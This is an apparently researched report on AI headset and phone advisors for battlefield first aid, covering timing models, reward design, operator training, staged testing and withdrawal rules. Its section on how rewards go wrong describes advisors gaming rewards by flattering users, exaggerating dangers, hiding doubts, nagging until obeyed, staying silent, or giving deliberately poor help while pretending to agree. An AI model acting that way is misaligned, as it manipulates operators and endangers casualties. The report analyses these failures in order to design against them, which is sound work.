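Wang and colleagues gave models the few seconds before an instructor's remark and had them predict which of three types it would be. The best models identified about 45 percent of the corrections. Every test clip led up to a remark, so the study did not test whether a model could choose when to speak.

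*EgoInstruct* (2025) records face-to-face teaching from both people's viewpoints. This should help researchers study how teachers and learners respond to each other, but HoloAssist is closer to remote guidance because a teacher in the room can point or demonstrate. Neither dataset is an obvious source of justified refusals, since the learners had come to be taught and were not under fire.

### Models that decide when to speak

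Newer projects train models to watch live video and decide at short intervals whether to say something. *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* (2025) describes a model that gives written guidance. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) adapts the HoloAssist recordings to train a model that speaks aloud. *StreamCoach* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to coach basketball, soccer and bouldering, and *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from videos of cooking, handling objects, daily tasks and fitness.

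| Project | How it scores timing | How it scores content |
|---|---|---|
| *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* | An AI judge rates whether responses come at suitable moments | The judge also rates correctness, efficiency and overall helpfulness |
| Kim | A remark must start between 2.5 seconds before and 1.5 seconds after the instructor's | Similarity in meaning to the instructor's remark, plus an AI judge |
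| Liang and colleagues | A remark must come within two seconds of the expert's | An AI judge checks the detail, the verdict and the suggested correction |
| Liu and colleagues | The model must speak at some moments and stay silent at others | An AI judge rates what it says when it should speak |

Good moments to speak are rare, which makes them hard to learn. In the recordings Kim used for testing, instructors started a remark about once every 22 seconds. A model that decided every second whether to start speaking would be right more than 95 percent of the time if it always stayed silent.

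Kim first trained a model to imitate the instructors. The model then produced ten versions of its behavior for each minute of training video, and software scored their timing. Further training made the model more likely to produce the best version than one of the worst. This raised the share of instructors' remarks that the model matched from 23.5 to 28.5 percent. Voice systems from Google and OpenAI matched only about 2 percent, because they mostly wait for the user to speak first.

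A spoken warning also takes time. When a remark called for an action, Kim's final model finished speaking an average of 1.75 seconds before the person acted, close to the human instructors' 1.69 seconds. But in 28 percent of these cases, it was still talking when the action began. A warning not to pull out a piece of shrapnel therefore has to begin with "don't", because the person may act before hearing the rest.

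Liang and colleagues rewarded timing with a formula that discourages both silence and talking too much. If the expert speaks *N* times and the model *M* times, the reward is 2*S*/(*N* + *M*), where *S* is the total credit for remarks that match the expert's. A remark in the same second earns 1, one a second away earns 2/3, and one two seconds away earns 1/3. Suppose the expert speaks four times in a minute. A model that speaks five times and matches three of the expert's remarks to the second earns 0.67. A model that never speaks earns 0, and one that speaks every second earns 0.125, even though it matches all four.

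They also rewarded content separately and tested each reward alone.

| | Before rewards | Timing reward only | Content reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing score, out of 1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expert criticisms the model matched | 43% | 46% | 65% | 65% |
| Content score, out of 5 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.49 |

The content reward improved what the model said but made its timing slightly worse, and the timing reward did little for content. With both rewards, this fairly small model scored 1.49 on content, more than twice the 0.68 of Claude Opus 5.5, which had watched each whole video before answering. A score of 1.49 is still low, partly because missed remarks count as zero. Sports coaching is also forgiving, since a player who gets a late tip can take another shot.

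### DARPA's task-guidance program

DARPA announced a program for such assistants in 2021. DARPA's *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance* describes headset assistants that learn a task from checklists, manuals and training videos, then watch the user work and help correct errors. The intended users include medics and mechanics.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated the early prototypes on three kitchen tasks: making pinwheels, brewing pour-over coffee and microwaving a mug cake. Over four weeks, the evaluators tested the systems by doing some steps wrong and others slightly wrong, and by working in difficult lighting. They called the error-recognition results "mixed". No system was clearly the best, and the systems never all caught the same error. The evaluators suggested combining approaches, since one system might catch what another missed. The laboratory's account gives no error rates or separate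 timing scores.

The next round included applying a tourniquet, fixing a small engine and checking a Black Hawk helicopter before flight. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (2025) describes trials of a headset assistant in tactical field care and copilot monitoring, but calls its findings qualitative. Models tested on the EgoMAGIC videos, which DARPA's program funded, missed most of the steps in applying a tourniquet. An assistant that loses track of the current step will interrupt at the wrong moment, no matter how well it has learned from human instructors.

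### How rewards go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts and the model learns to do more of whatever scores well. This can produce behavior the developer did not want.

User ratings are the easiest scores to collect, but they favor advisors that agree with the user. A rifleman who wants to loosen a tourniquet on himself or a comrade will probably give a better rating to an app that lets him. If the wounded soldier then dies, the app may never be rated.

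An app rewarded whenever the operator obeys may learn to warn him that his friend will die if he skips a trivial step, to hide its doubts, or to repeat itself until he gives in. A high compliance rate may also mean that he has stopped checking the advice.

Penalizing every interruption favors silence, as Liu and colleagues found with their own scoring. A correct silence earned 100 points, while a correct intervention earned only the score an AI judge gave its content. Dispider stayed silent at 99.9 percent of the test moments and scored 43.6, ahead of GPT-5.2, which often spoke and scored 38.9. The problem was worse when they tested 100 videos second by second, because most moments then required silence. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored 90.3 on that test, although it gave a needed response at only 1.6 percent of the moments.

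Rewarding an advisor for timing can also make it talk too much. With one training setting, Kim's model matched 37 percent of the instructors' remarks, up from 28.5 percent. But a smaller share of its own remarks were well timed, and the AI judge rated it less helpful. A well-timed remark may also be wrong. Chen checked 25 mistake alarms that had earned credit for their timing, and 13 named a different mistake from the one in the annotations.

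### A reward with separate parts

A better reward would score four things separately. The table is a sketch, and nobody has tested this combination on a field advisor.

| Part | What earns credit | What loses credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Advice that physicians judge sound, given what the app could know | Harmful or invented advice, even if the casualty survives |
| Timing | A remark that ends before the operator has to act | A late warning, or talk that distracts him from a difficult step |
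| Justified objection | A plain warning about a serious mistake, firmer if he ignores it | Silence about the mistake, exaggeration, or an objection to a sound choice |
| Yielding | Real help with his plan after a lawful decision | More arguing, deliberately poor help, or pretending to agree |

A developer could give no credit for an entire exercise in which the app gives an instruction likely to cause serious harm. If the parts of the score were just added up, twenty well-timed remarks could make up for one fatal instruction. The app should also get no credit for yielding if it never raised a needed objection, because the reward would then encourage sycophancy again. It also shouldn't get credit for helping a medic treat an enemy soldier last because of his uniform, since the Geneva rule forbids that.

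The penalty for a false warning should depend on how serious the possible mistake is. The formula for when to act applies here too, with the points for a valid warning as the benefit and the penalty for a false one as the harm. If the two are equal, a model that maximizes its score warns only when it is more than 50 percent sure of a mistake, which is far too high a threshold when the mistake could be a fatal overdose. For a crooked bandage, a penalty four times the reward would make the model warn only when it was more than 80 percent sure.

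Chen found a similar trade-off when training a model on moments that called for silence. The training cut the share of checks that raised a false alarm from about 18 to 7 percent, but the model also caught fewer mistakes. Medical leaders should set that balance, because it determines which injuries the app will miss.

A reward with several parts may not train a model well. Liang and colleagues got their best content scores by combining timing and content. But when Kim selected training examples that were better on both, the model did slightly worse on both than it had after imitation alone.

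Learning to yield also requires different training data. The person's actions in a recording are already fixed, so the model can't learn from it how anyone would react to its advice. Kim's method also plays every remark to the end, so it can't teach a model to stop when interrupted. A developer could have another language model play the operator and argue back. The simulated operator should sometimes have a good reason to refuse, such as incoming fire, and sometimes only a stubborn belief, so that the advisor doesn't learn to always insist or always give in.

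### What happens when people join an AI team

Operators need training too, because people may behave differently when they think a teammate is an AI. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a virtual spacecraft through rings. One pilot controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. In ten teams, all three pilots were human participants. In another 12, the third pilot was "Alice", supposedly an advanced AI but really an experienced experimenter with an altered voice.

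Teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings (p = 0.0001). The gap was clear on the medium and hard rings but not on the easy ones. These teams also talked less often and for less time, and the two participants pressed their controls more, perhaps to compensate for Alice. Less talk can't fully explain the gap, which remained in rounds where nobody was allowed to speak.

Qin and colleagues partly blame the AI's limited ability to adapt, which is an odd explanation because a person was playing the AI. The comparison also has weaknesses, since the all-human teams took part in an earlier phase and Alice used an ordinary monitor while the participants wore headsets. Still, an expert pilot should have helped a team of beginners.

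Each team flew three sessions on different days. Participants' trust in Alice rose each time, but the gap in performance was significant only in the second and third sessions. An army therefore can't assume that a team will work well with an AI just because its members have used it a few times and say they trust it.

### What surgical staff want from training

Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed surgeons, trainees, nurses and engineers for *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room* (20 people according to the results section, 22 according to the abstract). They showed each participant videos of GoNoGoNet, software that marks safe and dangerous areas during gallbladder removal.

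A single lecture would suit neither surgeons nor nurses. Surgeons wanted to know what data the software was trained on, how researchers had tested it, and when to overrule it. One worried that it might falsely reassure a surgeon who was about to injure a bile duct. Nurses expected to set up the equipment and deal with faults, so they wanted to practice outside the operating room and have a printed sheet of fixes.

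The surgeons also disagreed about how the software should behave. Some wanted it on throughout, while others wanted to switch it on for an occasional check. One wanted to see only markings with at least 90 percent confidence, but others liked the idea of a yellow zone as a signal to slow down. A team should settle these preferences before an operation, because a surgeon who expects a warning may think a blank screen means it is safe to cut.

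Lia and colleagues propose having support staff at every surgical operation for the first two weeks, then gradually reducing their help. Their study collected opinions about a system shown in a video and did not test whether any form of training improved surgery. No company can send a technician to every trench, so military exercises have to expose problems such as flat batteries and loose earpieces beforehand.

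### Joint exercises

Operators first need to practice with an advisor that is sometimes wrong. An advisor that averages one mistake in 50 steps would make none in about two-thirds of 20-step exercises, so trainers have to add mistakes. They should choose ones the operator can detect, such as an instruction to treat the uninjured leg. They should also tell operators that mistakes are more common in the exercise than in real use. Scoring should reward following good advice as well as rejecting bad advice, so that an operator can't pass by distrusting everything.

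Some of the mistakes should happen amid noise and time pressure, because people may follow a faulty machine in an emergency, as they did in the Georgia Tech experiment.

Operators should also practice reading instructions back. They don't need to repeat every word, but they should repeat the parts where a mistake would do the most harm, such as which leg to treat, the drug and the dose. A trainer can add static so that "fifteen" sounds like "fifty", then see whether a medic's read-back reveals the error before she draws up the drug. Trainees should sometimes also point to where they will treat, to show they have understood.

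Before each exercise, the team should agree on who decides what. The medic might decide on treatment and the platoon leader on movement, with the app allowed to interrupt only for a mistake that could kill or maim. Everyone should know what "stop" means and whom to obey if the app and a remote surgeon disagree. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had less than a minute to decide which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

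Finally, trainers should cut the link without warning, preferably halfway through a step. They might cut the camera first, then the remote surgeon, then the app. The operator has to carry on and, when the link returns, start by reporting what has changed. Some exercises should have no advisor, so medics keep the skills they will need if the phone breaks.

A medic could practice all this over several days, but most riflemen will get much less time. In an hour, a rifleman could apply a tourniquet three times: once with the app's help, once when the app names the wrong leg, and once when the phone goes dead halfway through.

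Recordings of these exercises could help train the advisor, because they would contain the refusals and lost links that are missing from videos of people assembling furniture. Developers would have to label the deliberate mistakes first, or the advisor might learn to make them, such as sending people to the wrong leg.

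## Testing an advisor before it guides real operations

Exercises can improve both an operator and an advisor without showing whether either is ready for a real casualty. Developers can test readiness in stages, starting with tests in which a bad answer harms nobody.

| Test | Who acts on the advice | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts judged by experts | Nobody | Whether the answers are medically sound | Whether a frightened person could ask the question or follow the answer |
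| Simulation | An operator treating a mannequin | How people use right and wrong advice | How they behave when a friend is really bleeding |
| Running alongside normal care | Nobody, since staff work as usual | Whether the system copes with real noise, speech and equipment | Whether its advice would have changed anything |
| Supervised use | An operator, with a qualified person ready to step in | Common faults in real care | Rare harms, and how the operator would do alone |
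| Randomized trial | Operators with the advisor, compared with others without it | Whether patients or missions do better | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |

Developers usually run these tests more than once. A new version of the language model can change any of the answers, so it has to go through every test again.

### Field Care GPT

Field Care GPT, a chatbot from the University of Pittsburgh, is at the stage described in the third row of the table. It runs on a laptop without an internet connection and draws on 29 military medical documents. *Reengineering Pathology Bot by Bot* (Borfitz, 2026) reports that an Eastern European country had asked for something its soldiers, who get three hours of medical training, could consult in the field. The country wanted 90 percent accuracy because it considered having nothing much worse.

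*On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) describes a pilot of a chatbot that Tran co-invented. Six referees judged its answers to 14 questions about burns, crush injuries, smoke inhalation and other trauma, and on average found 95.2 percent of them acceptable. If every referee judged all 14 answers, that is 80 of 84 judgements, and the spread of scores is consistent with four referees accepting every answer and two rejecting two each. The listed complaints concerned the wording of two answers and the order of the advice. The wrong order can be serious, because a patient who is bleeding heavily may die if a soldier checks the airway before stopping the bleeding.

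The answers took 48 seconds on average. That is acceptable for a question about fever in the sixth hour, but a rifleman who needs to know where to put a tourniquet can't wait that long.

In a later, larger test with 200 prompts, the chatbot answered 98 percent correctly and took 32 seconds on average, according to Borfitz. Tran blamed the other 2 percent on "bad prompts" such as "My arm is burning", which could refer to a fire or a rash. But a frightened soldier may well say that, and a good advisor would ask whether the arm is on fire. A test should count a wrong guess as the advisor's failure. The chatbot also said it didn't know when testers asked about the weather and sports figures. Medical questions that its documents don't cover would be a harder and more useful test.

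In the field exercise with first responders in rural California, all the chatbot's answers arrived within 60 seconds, and Tran reports no inappropriate ones. Because the chatbot only ran in parallel, the exercise can't show whether the responders would have followed its advice, or whether a casualty would have been better off. The chatbot was also part of Northern Strike, a large military exercise in Michigan, in August 2026.

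The evaluators were doctors, surgeons and a former Special Forces medic, who know far more than a soldier with three hours of training. To test whether the chatbot is better than nothing, a group of such soldiers would have to attempt the same problems without it. Tran's slides list the results as submitted for publication in 2026.

### What 14 or 200 prompts can establish

If a system's true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance that a test of 14 independent prompts produces none is (1 − *p*)^14. When *p* is 5 percent, this chance is 49 percent, so the system would get through the test without a dangerous answer about half the time.

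If none of *n* test prompts produces a dangerous answer, the highest plausible value of *p*, the probability of a dangerous answer to any one prompt, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is called a 95 percent upper bound because, at that value of *p*, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* prompts is 5 percent.

| Independent prompts with no dangerous answer | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
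| 14 | 19.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same figure. Having six referees judge the same 14 answers makes the judgement of each answer more reliable, but the sample is still 14 answers.

Some answers in the 200-prompt study were wrong. If the 98 percent figure means four were wrong, the upper bound on the rate of wrong answers is about 4.5 percent. The 1.5 percent bound applies only to dangerous answers, and only if none of the four was dangerous.

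Even if only 1.5 percent of answers are dangerous, the risk adds up over repeated questions. A rifleman who looks after his comrade overnight might ask 20. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.985^20, or 26 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those in real use. Ten rewordings of one question about tourniquets are not independent, so they provide closer to one prompt's worth of evidence than ten.

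### Why expert prompts understate failures

A surgeon who writes a test prompt tends to include the facts that matter, in a sensible order, while the rifleman may describe the screaming and leave out the wound. Suppose 30 percent of messages in real use are unclear, and the app gives a dangerous answer to 10 percent of those but only 0.5 percent of clear ones. A test with only clear prompts would find a rate of about 0.5 percent, however many prompts it used, but the rate in real use would be about 3.4 percent, nearly seven times as high.

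Several studies have found that the wording of a message can change a model's advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), GPT-4o gave the right triage recommendation 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than clinicians. When the researchers rewrote the patients' messages in a more colorful tone, its accuracy fell by 10 points. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that changes in language style altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians', although the medical content stayed the same. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may be less affected by wording, but a developer has to test the model they plan to use.

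*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o also became less accurate when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively. It advises users to hedge and to provide a complete history with examination findings and test results. The rifleman can't do that as a doctor at a desk can, and he may well begin with an assertion like "I know you have to loosen these."

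Uncertainty at the scene can also expose faults. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test of an early Bing chatbot as a CPR call-taker. When the bystander was unsure whether the victim was breathing, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten attempts.

Novices would provide better prompts. Researchers could put soldiers with little training in front of a bleeding mannequin, play gunfire, record what they say to the app, and give the experts the recordings and the app's answers. Some offline systems do poorly even before such a test. *HandsOnAid* (2026) reports that an offline first-aid assistant scored only 2.51 out of 5 and warns that such a system could harm someone who follows its advice.

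### From recorded calls to patients

Testing an advisor on recordings of real emergencies is a useful step between written prompts and live use. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, an AI agent for coaching callers. It scored 100 percent on simulated calls, but its developers had designed it to fix failures in those same scenarios. The team then compared ChatCPR's instructions with the dispatchers' on a separate set of real 911 calls, and ChatCPR did better in every comparison.

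The second test was much fairer, but it had a limit shared by all tests on recordings. The callers were answering a dispatcher, not ChatCPR, so the test couldn't show whether ChatCPR's questions would have confused them. University at Buffalo's *Trauma triage study tests AI to boost EMS accuracy* (2026) reports a test on 133 pediatric trauma calls, in which a language model matched the staff's accuracy and helped clinicians correct misjudgements. That is encouraging about ordinary errors, but 133 calls are too few to learn much about rare ones.

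Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses software that reads what a clinician types during a visit and offers advice without being asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits there and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the software.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial to measure the AI's effect on patients. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, to work with or without the AI. The officers with the AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure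 were 23 percent lower with the AI, but this difference could still be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher).

Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They rated 92 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, and the experts considered only 18 of those decisions justified. The experts may have judged the clinicians too harshly, because the clinicians may have noticed things about the patient that they never typed. Even so, a test of a field advisor should count how often people reject its advice and how often they are right to do so.

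The researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment. They also estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. No army is likely to run a trial that large on its wounded, so armies will have to rely heavily on simulation when deciding whether to issue a field advisor.

### A trial with deliberate errors

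The most useful simulation would compare three versions of one advisor that share the same model, voice and medical content. The deferring version gives its recommendation once and helps with whatever the operator chooses. The instructing version gives orders and repeats them until the operator complies. The challenging version goes along with the operator unless it detects a serious mistake, in which case it objects up to twice and then helps.

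Researchers would also decide in advance when the advisor is wrong and when the person it guides is wrong. A trial of how an advisor should behave needs both kinds of error, whereas the Czech ventilator study compared medics with and without an AI.

| Who is wrong | An example with a tourniquet | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both want to leave a working tourniquet tight | Whether the advisor wastes time or raises false objections |
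| Operator | He believes he should loosen it now and then | Whether the advisor can stop him |
| Advisor | It names the uninjured leg | Whether he refuses |
| Both | He wants to loosen it, and the advisor tells him to | Whether either recovers when blood appears |

The researchers can easily make the advisor wrong by using software to insert an error. To make the operator wrong, they could put an outdated rule in his briefing or have an actor playing another soldier insist on it. They must tell him the rule is outdated before he leaves, or he may use it on a real casualty.

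Each participant would use only one version, since habits learned with one could carry over to the next. They would face each of the four situations twice, once with plenty of time and once with the casualty bleeding fast, with the eight cases in random order. Half of the advice in those cases would be wrong, and participants would soon learn to distrust the app, so the researchers should mix in many ordinary cases. They should recruit both novices and medics and analyze the two groups separately.

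Suppose 30 percent of misinformed operators harm the patient with one version and 15 percent with another. The trial would need roughly 120 such decisions for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each participant supplies two, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so about 80 people per version would be safer than 60. That means 240 novices and 240 medics, which is large for a simulation, but an army could find them more easily than 100,000 patients.

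| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions | Physicians watch video without sound, so they don't know which version spoke, and mark steps that would probably kill or maim |
| Time to the critical step | Seconds until the step works, such as when the simulated bleeding stops |
| Justified and unjustified overrides | Whether the operator had good reason to reject the advice, given what he could observe |
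| Missed objections | Serious mistakes the advisor lets pass, with false objections counted separately |
| Calibration | The Brier score of the advisor's stated confidence |
| Performance after the link is lost | Harmful actions and completed steps in the ten minutes after the advisor goes silent |

The researchers should choose the main measure before the test begins. The best candidate is the number of harmful actions, including any failure to finish a lifesaving step in time. Without those failures in the count, an advisor could score well by keeping the operator too busy to act. The researchers could also collect trust ratings, as In the Moment does, but operators may trust an advisor that harms patients.

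The overall winner depends on how often each kind of error occurs. The next table uses invented rates of harm, in percent, and assumes for simplicity that they are the same for novices and medics.

| Version | Neither wrong | Operator wrong | Advisor wrong | Both wrong | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring | 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Instructing | 2 | 10 | 45 | 60 | 29.3 |
| Challenging | 3 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 23.3 |

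The challenging version has the lowest average rate of harm, but that average treats all four situations as equally common, which is true only in the trial. If, in real cases, the advisor is wrong 10 percent of the time and novices 33 percent, including 3 percent in which both are wrong, the rate of harm is 15.4 percent with the deferring version, 9.2 percent with the instructing version and 10.7 percent with the challenging version. If medics using the same advisor are wrong in only 5 percent of cases, including 1 percent in which both are wrong, the deferring version does best, with a rate of 4.7 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for the instructing version and 5.7 percent for the challenging version. The researchers should therefore publish the result for each situation separately, so that an army can apply its own estimate of how often its soldiers and its app are wrong.

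### What existing standards require

DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022 by an international group of experts, covers the stage when clinicians first use an AI system with real patients on a small scale. Researchers who follow it report who the users were and how they trained, how often they disagreed with the system, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. It fits the supervised stage well. But it covers only reporting and sets no minimum score, so a study of a dangerous advisor could still follow it fully. It also doesn't require researchers to introduce deliberate errors, which would be unethical with patients.

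Medical-device law can keep a product off the market. In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a device, but only if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The rifleman is not a health professional and has no time for a review, so an app that told him how to treat a particular wound probably would not qualify.

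The same regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can also review military products. Air Force Medicine's *Combat Casualty Care Technology Receives FDA Breakthrough Designation* describes AI-GUIDE, a device that helps users reach a blood vessel quickly in patients bleeding inside the torso. A breakthrough designation speeds up development and review but is not an approval. The FDA also lets developers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes, including how they will test each one. That suits a language model whose developer updates it often, though the developer can hardly anticipate every way a new model might behave differently.

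Device rules tend to neglect what US defence law calls operational testing, a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. By that definition, neither a demonstration by the developer's staff nor a test with surgeons as the users would count. However, the strictest requirements apply to major weapons programs, and a phone app costs too little to be one, so an army that buys an advisor would have to choose to hold it to the same standard.

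### Reporting incidents and withdrawing a system

Testing has to continue after an army issues the app, because an app that gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test prompts may still give one in every 1,000 answers. FDA rules generally give manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and five working days when they must act to prevent a serious risk to the public. An app on thousands of phones could repeat one bad instruction many times within five days. Units should therefore report serious incidents as soon as they have a connection. Each report should include the software version, what the operator said, what the app answered and what the operator did.

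Voluntary reports will miss many errors, because the rifleman may not know that the advice was wrong, and a casualty who dies can't report a problem. Reviewers should also read a random sample of logs from cases that seemed to go well, and soldiers should be able to report their own mistakes without punishment.

An army should write down the conditions for withdrawing the app before any soldier gets it, because afterwards its sponsors will have reasons to explain each incident away. If the app gives even one confirmed instruction that would probably kill someone, the army should switch off the function that produced it until someone finds the cause. A numerical rule helps in less clear cases. For example, if an army accepts one serious error per 1,000 casualties, it should expect an average of 0.5 in the first 500. At that rate, there would be three or more only 1.4 percent of the time, so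 the army should withdraw the app if a third error occurs within those 500.

Withdrawing the whole app could also lead to deaths if soldiers have no other guidance. The phone should instead fall back to a short, fixed script for bleeding, breathing and keeping warm, which physicians can check line by line.

An order to withdraw a version of the app may not reach phones cut off by jamming, where soldiers depend on the app most. Each version could therefore carry an expiry date, after which the phone switches to the script unless it has received confirmation that the version is still safe. If the period is too short, a unit that has been out of contact for two weeks loses its advisor just when evacuation is least likely, but a longer period means soldiers may keep following an instruction already known to be wrong. An army should base the period on how long its units go without a connection,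 and the app should warn the operator a day ahead so that the switch doesn't surprise him while he is asking about a dose.
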